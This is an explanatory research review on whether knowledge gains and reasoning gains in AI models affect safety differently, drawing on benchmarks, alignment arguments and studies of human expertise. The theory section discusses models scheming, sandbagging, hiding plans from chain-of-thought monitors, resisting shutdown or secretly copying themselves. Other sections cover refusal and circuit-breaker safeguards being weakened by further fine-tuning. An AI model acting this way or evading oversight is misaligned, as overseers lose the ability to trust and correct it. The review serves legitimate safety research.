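# Do AI capability gains from added knowledge affect safety differently from gains in reasoning?

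## What counts as a knowledge gain, a reasoning gain and a tested safety property

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Its developer usually tests it for safety before release, for example by checking whether it declines requests for help with a weapon. The model rarely stays the same after release, because companies connect it to search engines, give it software tools, train it further on their own documents, or let it work longer on each question. Some of these changes improve its answers by supplying information, and others by making better use of information it already had. Whether that difference matters for safety is an open question in AI safety research, and it has practical consequences because people keep relying on test results long after the system has changed.

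LitQA2 tests AI systems on narrow factual questions about biology whose answers appear in the full text of a particular paper but not in its abstract. In *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory reported that an agent (a model that works through a task in several steps) running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 8 points higher on LitQA2 with the team's own literature retriever than with web search. Now imagine a second experiment in which the same agent keeps web search and gains the same 8 points by reasoning longer about the search results. Suppose also that the developer had tested the model before either change, and that it declined nearly every dangerous request. Does that safety result still hold after the change of retriever, and does it hold after the increase in reasoning?

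### Two kinds of gain

The *base system* is the version of the model that its developer tested for safety. An *augmented system* is the base system with added documents, tools or further training. A *knowledge gain* is an improvement on some task that comes from having more relevant information, either in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in its input text. A *reasoning gain* is an improvement that comes from better or longer use of information the system already has.

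Psychologists draw a similar distinction in people between crystallized intelligence, which is stored knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. One way to apply this distinction to an AI system is to define crystallized intelligence as its score with very little thinking, such as a single pass through the network, and fluid intelligence as the increase in that score when it uses its full allowance of thinking.

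Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, turned much the same idea into arithmetic. They prompted 15 models to answer exam questions immediately, and then again after reasoning step by step. With A for accuracy:

knowledge = A(fast)

reasoning = A(slow) − A(fast)

The model QwQ 32B scored 77.7% on a broad multiple-choice exam when it answered immediately and 85.6% when it reasoned first, a gain of 7.9 points from reasoning.

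The fast score measures what a model can recall immediately, which is less than what it has stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, using mostly simple factual questions that don't need to be worked out. With reasoning on, the models reached correct answers that they almost never produced with it off, even over 100 tries. Part of the benefit didn't depend on what the reasoning contained. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one question set still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Most of the rest seems to have come from the model writing down related facts before it answered. Giving the model a short list of those facts, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the gain. All of this is fluid intelligence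 by the operational definition, even though it is memory in any ordinary sense.

Training can also blur the line between knowledge gains and reasoning gains. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions without written reasoning. It used reinforcement learning (RL), the standard way to teach models to reason, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. The researchers removed from the test every fact that appeared in training, yet Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on one question set. The untrained models could usually produce the same answers if they got 256 tries, so the training had mostly made facts they already held easier to produce. This counts as a knowledge gain if the term covers anything that raises the score without written reasoning, but not if it requires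 new information.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) attributes reasoning models' advantage on recall to better navigation of stored knowledge, and reports that the advantage grows when the fact lies deeper in a hierarchy. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), simply telling one model to think step by step raised its recall by a little over one point on each of two question sets but did not help on mathematics. The effect is small, but it suggests that models trained to reason about mathematics don't automatically reason well about their own memory.

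Providing "better documents" can itself involve a good deal of reasoning. The retriever in *EMBL AI Librarian* uses a second language model, GLM-5, to turn the question into up to seven searches of a literature database, read the candidate passages and pick out the relevant sentences. The agent then receives information that another model's reasoning has selected.

The distinction can still be useful, but a score alone doesn't show whether a gain is in knowledge or reasoning, so it is safer to start with what the experimenter changed.

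### The routes to improvement

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) fetches documents related to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. A *tool* is a program the model can call, such as a Python interpreter or an email client. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that connects it to tools, splits up tasks or calls it repeatedly. Training on content puts information into the weights, usually through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example texts, or *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains it on machine-written documents that resemble the ordinary text in its original training data. Training to reason relies mostly on RL. A model can also think for longer when answering by writing a longer *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that precedes its answer.

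| Route | Weights | Input at answer time | Actions open to the system | Usual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | same | documents added | same, unless the model runs its own searches | knowledge |
| Tools and scaffolds | same | tool output added | wider | either |
| Training on content | changed | same | same | knowledge |
| Training to reason | changed | same, plus a longer chain of thought | same | reasoning |
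| More thinking at answer time | same | longer chain of thought | same | reasoning |

Tools are the awkward row, because a tool need not add any knowledge. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, ran leading models of the time on more than 1,900 biology research tasks, with and without web search and code execution. Tools helped a lot on questions whose answers sit in a paper, a patent or a clinical trial record, and there the credit goes to search. They also helped a lot on tasks with DNA sequences, and there the likely cause is code. One such task is to work out GC content, the share of letters in a DNA sequence that are G or C. When the prompt includes the sequence, the model has everything it needs, and it still miscounts. A few lines of Python don't. (Some code tools do bring facts along. The Python tool in one developer's sequence tests included Biopython, a library that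 comes with lookup tables for the genetic code.)

The same benchmark separates having information from using it by asking each question about a scientific figure in three versions. The model gets the figure, the whole paper, or neither, and in the last case it must find the paper. Scores fell at each step. Laurent and colleagues concluded that improvements in reasoning alone will not be enough for work that depends on documents. That seems right for questions of this type, since a model can't use reasoning to recover a measurement that exists only in a paper's supplementary table.

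### Unwillingness and ignorance

After the initial training on text, developers make a model safer mainly through SFT on examples of good answers, including polite refusals, and through RL in which people or other models score its replies. They then test it, usually measuring what it can do (capability) separately from what it tends to do (propensity). Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open model for programming, describes capability tests in biology, chemistry and hacking, and a propensity test of whether the model contradicts its own knowledge when a prompt puts it under pressure. For harmful requests the common measures are the *refusal rate*, the share of requests a model declines, and the *unsafe-response rate*, the share of its answers that a judge (usually another model) labels harmful.

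All such results depend on the test set-up. Meta gave the model only basic tools in its hacking tests and warned that more elaborate scaffolding might reveal more ability. It also left out the case of a malicious user who trains the model further.

A model can do well on a test of harmful requests in two ways. It may have the information and decline to give it, which is safety through *unwillingness* (shorthand for a trained tendency, with no claim about what the model wants). Or it may have nothing useful to give, which is safety through *ignorance*. The two can't always be distinguished by score, because reluctance and inability can each be mistaken for the other. In Meta's comparison tests, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about a hacking challenge but took none of the steps, and this reluctance may partly explain why it solved none of the hard challenges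 in one set.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dual-use biology from the training text and trained models from scratch on the rest. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the text. They tested the models with fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on those questions but as well as unfiltered models on everything else. However, they did well on an open-book test, where the input included a passage containing the answer.

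For comparison, the team used circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. This is closer to unwillingness than to ignorance, because the model did learn the material. Models with this safeguard resisted answering even when a supplied passage contained the answer, but some further training on harmless Wikipedia text weakened the safeguard. The filtered models stayed ignorant after the same training, but filtering failed when the passages were supplied. None of the protections held when the team combined supplied passages with further training on the subject itself.

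The best reason to keep the two apart is that passing a safety test doesn't show which kind of protection produced the result, and that determines which additions one should worry about. O'Brien's team suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training text, but not for general propensities such as toxicity or readiness to comply, which don't require precise knowledge.

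### A fair comparison

To find out what an addition does, measure two things on the base system and again on the augmented one, with the same test items both times. Let C be the share of ordinary task questions the system gets right, and U its unsafe-response rate on a fixed set of harmful requests. The changes are

ΔC = C(augmented) − C(base)

ΔU = U(augmented) − U(base)

Comparing ΔU between a knowledge route and a reasoning route is tempting but unfair if one of them improved the system far more than the other. The comparison has to be at equal ΔC. The numbers in this table are invented:

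| System (invented numbers) | C | U | ΔC | ΔU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 4% | – | – |
| With documents | 62% | 10% | +12 | +6 |
| With full-length reasoning | 74% | 12% | +24 | +8 |
| With reasoning cut short | 62% | 6% | +12 | +2 |

Adding documents looks more dangerous than adding reasoning when the reasoning is shortened to give the same 12-point gain. The first three rows alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

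The unsafe-response rate also depends on whether the judge counts failed attempts as unsafe. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, the base system declines 90, attempts 6 without producing anything usable, and gives real help with 4. With documents, it still declines 90, but all 10 attempts succeed. The refusal rate stays at 90%, and a judge that counts every attempt as unsafe would report 10% both times. A judge that looks for usable content would report a rise from 4% to 10%. The documents made the system more able to help with harmful requests, but no more willing. To detect this, a study has to record both whether the model tried and whether it succeeded.

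Matching two systems on capability is difficult because they may be equal on one test and far apart on another. On questions like those in LitQA2, extra reasoning may not let a model catch up with one given added knowledge, because the answer is in a paper the first model doesn't have. It also matters whether the *content* of an addition made the model less safe. Any further training might weaken a safeguard, as the Wikipedia text did, and any long input might distract a model from its safety training. A good experiment therefore includes a neutral version of the addition, such as irrelevant documents, bland training text, or filler in place of reasoning.

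Developers often have only half of the comparison. Meta found that a prompt with a fixed series of reasoning steps raised its model's honesty score from 44.8% to 56.8%, and noted that it did not know what the prompt did to general ability. (The prompt also told the model to always state what it knows to be true, so the improvement can't all go to reasoning.)

### What the evidence has to answer

The recall studies give reason to doubt that knowledge gains and reasoning gains can be separated, but the fast-and-slow comparison of 15 models provides some evidence that they can. In that comparison, reasoning added an average of 19.0 points in mathematics and 0.5 in biology and medicine. We would not expect such a difference if the two scores measured the same thing.

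A learned improvement can carry over to similar tasks, which psychologists call *near transfer*, or to dissimilar ones, which they call *far transfer*. Intuitively, added knowledge produces near transfer and better reasoning produces far transfer, but this needs checking. For example, the retriever in *EMBL AI Librarian* searches the literature, yet it also gave a gain of 11.3 points on tasks that involve manipulating biological sequences.

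Whether the safety behaviour a developer tested survives each kind of gain depends partly on how widely the gain affects the model's answers. If an addition affects only questions near its own subject, the developer can retest those and leave the rest alone. If it affects everything, the developer needs to redo all the tests, because retesting only the subject of the new documents would miss damage elsewhere.

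## Theoretical arguments that the two kinds of gain differ in risk

There are theoretical reasons to expect knowledge gains and reasoning gains to affect safety differently, but they don't all support the same conclusion. Only the first argument below, about scheming, explicitly distinguishes between the two. The others concern capability in general, AI agents, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), so we have to infer what they imply for each kind of gain.

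### Scheming and weak fluid intelligence

A model *schemes* if it pursues aims of its own while hiding them from the people who oversee it. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence?* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, ties this risk to reasoning. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training gives language models a lot of crystallized intelligence, but much less fluid intelligence than people have.
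2. Successful scheming may require very good general reasoning, because the model has to deceive several layers of oversight.
3. So while fluid intelligence stays weak, the risk of successful scheming stays low, even in models that are excellent at technical work.

The layers of oversight include capability tests, tools that look for signs of deception inside the network, narrow AI systems that act as overseers, and ordinary computer security. A model that is *sandbagging* deliberately does badly on a test so that developers underestimate it. To do this, it has to work out which tests matter and how badly to do on them. If it works this out in its chain of thought, an overseer can read the plan. To keep the plan out of its chain of thought, it would have to do all of the planning in a single pass through the network.

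The post's author gives only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence will make AI progress seriously slower than the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The author gives no probability for the claim about scheming, which is hedged only with "might". The author also lists evidence against the first premise. For example, models have become much better at chess, although the number of chess games in their training text probably hasn't changed much since 2023.

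The premise about scheming is also open to doubt. Training text includes many stories about deception and papers about how developers monitor AI systems. A model trained on descriptions of its monitor needs less ingenuity to get around it, so knowledge could partly substitute for reasoning. Scheming is also only one risk. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs a knowledgeable model that complies, and the post describes AI as already superhuman in parts of cybersecurity.

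Commenters on the post disagreed about whether weak fluid intelligence is good in the long run. One thought it was, as long as it doesn't create an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that a better method could suddenly exploit. Another thought it made the long-run odds worse. Much safety research consists of experiments on current language models, and the researchers expect the results to extend to future ones. If current models learn inefficiently, companies have a strong incentive to look for a design that learns faster from less data, and finding one would cause a jump in capability for which nobody had prepared. The post also concedes that current safety techniques may not work on a more data-efficient kind of AI. Weak fluid intelligence could therefore make current models safer but still leave people badly prepared for their successors.

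The argument predicts that, if oversight stays the same, a reasoning gain will increase the share of covert attempts that succeed, and that a knowledge gain of the same size will not. Among other tests, *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence?* proposes removing some knowledge from a model and seeing whether the model can work it out again from first principles. If it can, a reasoning gain alone could undo the safety that comes from ignorance, such as O'Brien's team produced by filtering biology out of the training text.

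### Does alignment keep up with capability?

A system is *aligned* to the extent that it pursues what people want it to pursue. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argued that alignment will fall behind once an AI system can master fields far outside its training. His argument has four steps:

1. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training pulls a system towards general competence from many directions.
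2. Nothing pulls its goals towards its developers' goals with similar strength.
3. A competent system has reasons to get around restrictions such as accepting shutdown, because they interfere with almost any goal.
4. So when competence spreads far beyond the training tasks, alignment will by default fail to spread with it.

Soares calls this transition the "sharp left turn". He imagines a company that trains an AI system in video games. The company teaches it to let certain characters remove it from the game, and also trains it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the turn, the second lesson still holds, because it concerns accuracy, but the system starts to resist shutdown. His main analogy is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt passing on their genes as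 their goal, and they invented condoms.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the AI company Goodfire, suggests why reasoning may correct a model's false beliefs but not its unintended desires. If training leaves a model with a false hunch that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2, some code that depends on a wrong answer will eventually fail, and the model will track down the error. But if training meant to teach niceness also leaves the model with some desire to make people dependent on it, no code will fail because of that. If the model examines the desire at all, it will judge it by its other desires.

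A passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, suggests that this argument applies to both knowledge and reasoning. Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes the passage in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the whole dispute. Yudkowsky treats wrong beliefs and faulty ways of updating beliefs as separate problems, and holds that experience corrects both but not goals. Beliefs correspond roughly to knowledge and ways of updating them to reasoning, so on this view either kind of gain can outpace alignment, though in different ways. New knowledge gives a system options that its safety training never covered. Better reasoning lets it discover such options for itself and notice when a rule keeps it from reaching a goal.

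The evolution analogy gives knowledge a larger role than one might expect. Byrnes points out that people today have basically the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, who made stone tools. Modern contraception and nuclear weapons came from accumulated knowledge, while the underlying ability to reason stayed more or less constant. But people produced that knowledge themselves, by generating ideas, selecting the sound ones and building on them without supervision. By contrast, when a developer gives a model a document, a person has chosen the document and can ask beforehand what it makes possible.

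Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, took the opposite view, arguing mainly that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. In training from human feedback, the *reward model*, which scores the main model's answers, is often only a small component added to a language model, and it works well. Young children know what they want long before they are any good at getting it. A system can also usually do fine by assuming that an outcome is bad when it is unsure, but caution won't get a difficult task done. Finally, people talk about values all the time, so a model learns about them from its ordinary training text with almost no extra training.

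Byrnes illustrates this side of the dispute with a super-plague, which he doesn't know how to make but is firmly against making. If a model's values work like that, teaching it how to make one doesn't change its objection, because it objected before it had the knowledge. Better reasoning should even help, since it lets the model recognise a super-plague under an unfamiliar description.

The main difficulty is that a model can know what people value without acting on it. Soares anticipated this, writing that a model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly on trained habit. He also warns that a system trained directly against a reward model may find bad answers that score well, especially when the system is much more powerful than the reward model. Reasoning gains in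 particular make a system better at searching for such answers, so even on Millidge's account they could reduce safety unless the reward model improves too.

Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to assumptions about supervision. Optimists assume that the AI has a robust motivation to be helpful or obedient that guides it in new situations. Pessimists doubt that this motivation would survive if the AI kept revising its own concepts and options with nobody checking. Byrnes leans towards pessimism, and adds that today's models can't settle the question because they haven't yet begun open-ended learning on their own. Soares concedes that people who doubt his view will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, but he lists things that could change his own mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence.

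Researchers can already test a weaker version of the claim. They could train a model to follow a safety rule in some situations, then measure its ability and how reliably it follows the rule in less and less familiar ones. If Soares is right, the model should stop following the rule in some situations where it is still competent. On Millidge's view, it should still apply the rule to tasks that are too hard for it to carry out. Repeating the measurements after a knowledge gain, and again after a reasoning gain of equal size, would show whether either one widens the gap between the model's ability and its rule-following.

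### From answers to actions

Developers can't watch a model in every situation, so many safety tests describe a situation and ask what the model would do. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited set of tests, the model is a babysitter who can either expose a child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers reveal little about what an agent built on the same model would do.

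The assumption they attack is *scaffold-generalization*: a model's responses to described situations carry over to its behaviour in real ones, once a scaffold connects it to tools. With that assumption stated, their argument is short:

1. A questionnaire can establish that an agent is safe only if scaffold-generalization holds.
2. An agent differs from the bare model in its inputs, its possible outputs, its continuing interaction with its surroundings, and its internal processing.
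3. Differences of these kinds often change how models behave.
4. So nobody should infer an agent's safety from a questionnaire without separate evidence for scaffold-generalization.

(Questionnaires also require behaviour to carry over from one real situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young treat that problem only briefly, since most safety tests share it.)

One of their examples shows how different the inputs can be. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then has to answer whether it will. In the agent version, the model works in a cluttered workspace with colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's model update and a folder of deployment files. It has to infer that it is about to be replaced, and nobody mentions copying.

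They cite evidence that models often change their answers when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. This is a real problem for questionnaires, because if a model gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same scenario, at least one answer wrongly predicts its behaviour. Their evidence that tools make models more capable is less relevant, because a more capable model needn't be any more willing to cause harm. In one study they cite, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about dates and times, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9%. Experiments in which models refuse harmful requests in chat but carry them out as agents bear more directly on willingness. The two authors call their evidence preliminary and the underlying question open.

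Their argument also doesn't establish whether an agent will be more or less safe than the questionnaire suggests. One method they cite, *deliberative alignment*, made models more resistant to harmful requests by training them to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. An agent that reasons this way could turn out to be safer.

Documents change one of the four differences, the inputs, and longer thinking changes another, the internal processing. Tools can change all four at once, and they also let the system act, which is neither knowledge nor reasoning. Comparing a chat model with an agent therefore can't by itself show which change affected safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking safety tests against *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known bad tendency. If a test reliably catches these models across many scaffolds and situations,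 it measures at least something of what it should. Researchers could extend this by separately testing each model organism with only documents added, only longer reasoning, and only new actions. If the argument is right, the original questionnaire will become a worse guide to behaviour after at least some of these additions, and the comparison would show which.

### A formal account of fine-tuning

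The arguments so far do not define "safety" and "capability" mathematically. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) do so in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, but only for capability gained through further training. They consider two ways to teach a safety-trained model a new task without losing its safety training.

One is to mix in safety examples and limit how badly the model may do on them:

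minimize E_f[−log P_θ(y|x)]  subject to  E_p[−log P_θ(y|x)] ≤ ε₁

The other uses no safety examples and limits how far the weights may move:

minimize E_f[−log P_θ(y|x)]  subject to  ‖θ − θ_s‖ ≤ ε₂

x is a prompt, y is an answer, and θ stands for the model's weights. P_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. −log P_θ(y|x) is the *loss*, which is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. E_f is an average over the task data, with prompts drawn from a distribution D_f and answers from μ_f. E_p is an average over substitute ("proxy") safety data, with prompts from D_p and answers from μ_p. The proxy is needed because the original safety data, D_s and μ_s, is often unavailable to whoever does the fine-tuning. The weights before fine-tuning are θ_s, the bars ‖ ‖ measure distance, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits.

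The *safety gap* G_s is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss that is possible on that data. The *capability gap* G_f is the same thing for the task data. Smaller is better for both. For the set-up with safety examples, Chen and colleagues replace the strict limit with a penalty of strength λ on the safety loss. A larger λ means more emphasis on safety. Their main bound on the safety gap is:

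G_s = O(1/λ) + O(‖D_p − D_s‖) + O(E‖μ_p − μ_s‖) + O(E[KL(μ_s|μ_p)])

O(…) means "at most a constant times …". The differences in the middle two terms are total variation distances, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the distribution of substitute answers predicts the original ones. E is an average over the original safety prompts. The bound is tight when the penalty is strong and the substitute safety data closely resembles the original.

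Strengthening the penalty has a cost, which appears in the bound on the capability gap:

G_f ≤ λ Σ D_p(x) · KL(μ_p(x)|μ_f(x))

The sum includes only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data. As an invented example, suppose that λ is 0.5, that these shared prompts make up a tenth of the safety data, and that the two sets of answers to them have a divergence of 2. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If the two datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero.

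For the set-up that limits movement, the bound is simpler:

G_s(θ) ≤ L_s · ε₂ + G_s(θ_s)

L_s measures how sharply the safety loss can change near the original weights. The safety gap can grow by at most L_s times the distance the weights are allowed to move.

Chen and colleagues checked these results on Llama-2-7B, a small open model. The capability gap was smallest when the model learned to edit code, which they attribute to code prompts having little in common with the general instructions in the safety data. Limiting how far the weights could move could keep the safety gap small, but the model then learned less of the new task. However, the "safety data" was Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4, covering tasks such as summarization and reasoning. The experiments therefore measured how well the model kept its earlier training, not whether it refused harmful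 requests.

The formulas don't distinguish gains in knowledge from gains in reasoning. A list of chemistry questions with one-line answers differs from the same list with worked solutions only in μ_f. The main bound on the safety gap doesn't contain μ_f, so the guarantee is identical for both. Because the bound is an upper limit, the actual damage could be much smaller and could differ between the two. When the mix has no safety examples, as is often the case in ordinary fine-tuning, λ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

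A more basic omission is transfer between prompts. The capability bound assumes that the model can represent the desired answers to every prompt and that training finds the best solution. Under those assumptions, the two objectives conflict only on shared prompts. In practice, training on one prompt changes the answers to others, and knowledge and reasoning might differ in how far those changes spread. Retrieval and longer thinking also fall outside the account, because they leave the weights unchanged. The distance moved is then zero, so the last bound correctly implies no change on the old prompts. However, adding a retrieved document to a prompt creates a new prompt, which the bound doesn't cover.

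The account still suggests a useful experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with short factual answers and the other with worked reasoning, and stop when both have improved equally. If one copy loses more safety than the other, the difference must come from something that the bounds leave out.

### Four rival predictions

These arguments lead to two rival predictions about knowledge gains and two about reasoning gains. All four are for gains of equal size.

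| Prediction | Main reason to expect it | What a study should find |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gains stay local and harmless | New data builds skill mostly in its own field, and scheming needs general reasoning | No rise in unsafe responses, either inside the new subject or outside it |
| Knowledge gains outrun safety training | New information opens up options that the safety training never covered | The model still declines the old harmful requests but helps with newly possible ones |
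| Reasoning gains carry safety rules further | Judging is easier than doing, and a better reasoner can recognise harm in unfamiliar forms | The model declines more disguised harmful requests, and no more harmless ones |
| Reasoning gains help a model argue past the rules | A better reasoner notices when a rule blocks its goal and finds ways around it | The model recalls the rule, reasons its way to an exception and complies |

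A standard set of harmful requests written before the model gained the new information can't distinguish between the two predictions about knowledge, because under either one the model could still refuse every request in the set. The test must also include harmful tasks that the new information makes possible, and count attempts separately from successes.

Both predictions about reasoning could be true of the same model. It might get better at spotting a disguised request for a weapon and also better at justifying a forbidden shortcut in a long task. An average over both kinds of test could show no change, so a study has to report the two results separately.

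## Studies of human expertise and transfer

All four predictions depend on how far a gain spreads beyond what was learned. Psychologists have studied this in people for more than a century, usually by training someone on one task and testing them on another. Nearly all of their studies measure ability, so they are more directly relevant to capability than to safety. In a small separate literature, researchers have studied whether people who know more about ethics behave better.

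### What experts know

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared chess masters with weaker players and found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. The masters thought of better moves, and they could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and set up as much of it as possible on an empty board. On middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

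Chase and Simon proposed that a master's short-term memory holds only about five items, like anyone else's, but that the items are bigger. Each item is a *chunk*, a familiar group of pieces that the player remembers as one unit. Five chunks of four or five pieces each come to 20 pieces or more. To find where each chunk ended, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces as the players put them down, and treated a pause of two seconds or more as the start of a new chunk.

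The 1973 study had only three players, but its main finding has held up. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later replication, confirmed the two-second boundary, although its masters used much larger chunks than the 1973 master. The result for random positions needs correcting, since stronger players in other experiments reliably recalled slightly more of these positions than weaker players did, perhaps because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance.

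A skill that looks like reasoning can consist largely of knowledge. Chase and Simon thought that years of practice had replaced slow deduction with fast recognition. If that is right, reasoning can turn into knowledge over time, which is another reason not to infer from a score whether a model gained knowledge or reasoning.

The most extreme case of a narrow skill comes from Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*. Steve Faloon, a student and the paper's third author, listened to strings of digits and tried to repeat them in order. Over more than 230 hours of practice, his span rose from 7 digits to 79. Ericsson later described him in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. Faloon was a keen runner, and he remembered groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2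 seconds, a near-record mile. When the researchers switched him to letters after three months of practice, his span dropped back to about six, because he had learned a system for remembering digits and his memory was otherwise still ordinary.

Chase and Ericsson later proposed that skilled people store new material directly in long-term memory, with cues that let them retrieve it quickly. On this theory, practice expands working memory only for material that fits what the person already knows.

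Knowledge also changes what people notice in a problem. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics, and asked them to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. Both groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 and 8.6 on average). The undergraduates grouped problems with the same objects in them, such as "blocks on inclined planes", while the doctoral students grouped problems that fall under the same physical law, even when the problems looked nothing alike. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

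In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which objects and laws varied separately. One pair had identical wording except for the final question. A novice again sorted by objects, a physics professor sorted by laws, and a fourth-year undergraduate used a mixture of the two. Each of these results comes from only one person. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three whole classes, and their results contrasted with those of the original study. The novices in the original study were eight undergraduates who had just taken the same course, so they can't show much about how beginners vary.

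None of these studies separates knowledge from general ability, because chess masters and physicists may be high in both. Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, separated the two by testing German schoolchildren in grades 3, 5 and 7 on football knowledge and verbal aptitude. They divided the children into four groups, from high-aptitude experts to low-aptitude novices, and had them hear and read a story about a football match. In an experiment with 185 children, low-aptitude experts in seventh grade recalled 19.8 of the story's 36 ideas, and high-aptitude experts recalled 19.0. High-aptitude novices recalled only 13.1. Aptitude typically explained 1% to 3% of the variation in scores, while football knowledge usually explained more than 25%.

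This result doesn't establish that knowledge generally matters more than aptitude. Schneider and colleagues pointed out that the story was easy, and they expected general ability to matter more when texts are harder and readers know less about the subject. Their aptitude test also included vocabulary, which is itself stored knowledge. In a larger experiment with 576 children, the story contained contradictions, such as a fast player who later turns out to be slow. Readers can spot that one without knowing anything about football, and high-aptitude seventh graders did better on contradictions than low-aptitude ones.

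In a harder memory task, ability mattered as well as knowledge. Schneider and Bjorklund (1992), in *Expertise, aptitude, and strategic remembering*, asked younger children to sort lists of items and then recall them. On the football list, low-IQ experts did as well as high-IQ novices, but high-IQ experts still beat low-IQ experts.

### How far learning spreads

Schools once taught Latin partly because educators believed it strengthened the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this kind of belief on a small scale in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. Participants practised marking certain words on a printed page, such as those containing both *e* and *s*. Before and after the practice, they took tests with other letters or other kinds of words.

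One participant practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, became 30% faster and cut errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, the same person was barely faster, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Another participant's errors on other parts of speech fell from 15 to 4, so individual results varied widely. Eight people who took some of the tests twice with no practice in between were 5% to 14% faster the second time, so a modest gain in speed after training does not prove transfer.

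Thorndike and Woodworth concluded from these and other experiments that practice on one task helps with another only so far as the two have parts in common, a theory known as *identical elements*. Training on *e* and *s*, for instance, improved accuracy most on pairs that included one of those letters. The theory's weak point is that what counts as an element isn't defined in advance. If an abstract strategy can be one, two tasks with nothing visible in common may still share it. Thorndike and Woodworth tested only how well people performed after practice. They allowed that practice might help someone learn a new task faster without making them any better at it at first.

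People often miss an element that two problems share. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, only 8% of students found it unaided.

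Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large force, so the general divides the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. When the instructions told students to use this story as a hint, 76% solved the tumour puzzle. In a later experiment, students memorized the story along with two irrelevant ones. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution (92%). Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 did (20%), and probably only one of those had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so most of the students without a hint had the knowledge but didn't use it.

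The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. It is less clear what makes people notice an analogy by themselves. Needham and Begg (1991) describe one experiment in which reading two similar stories was enough, and another in which it was not enough once a new experimenter handed out the puzzle in a different ink and typeface.

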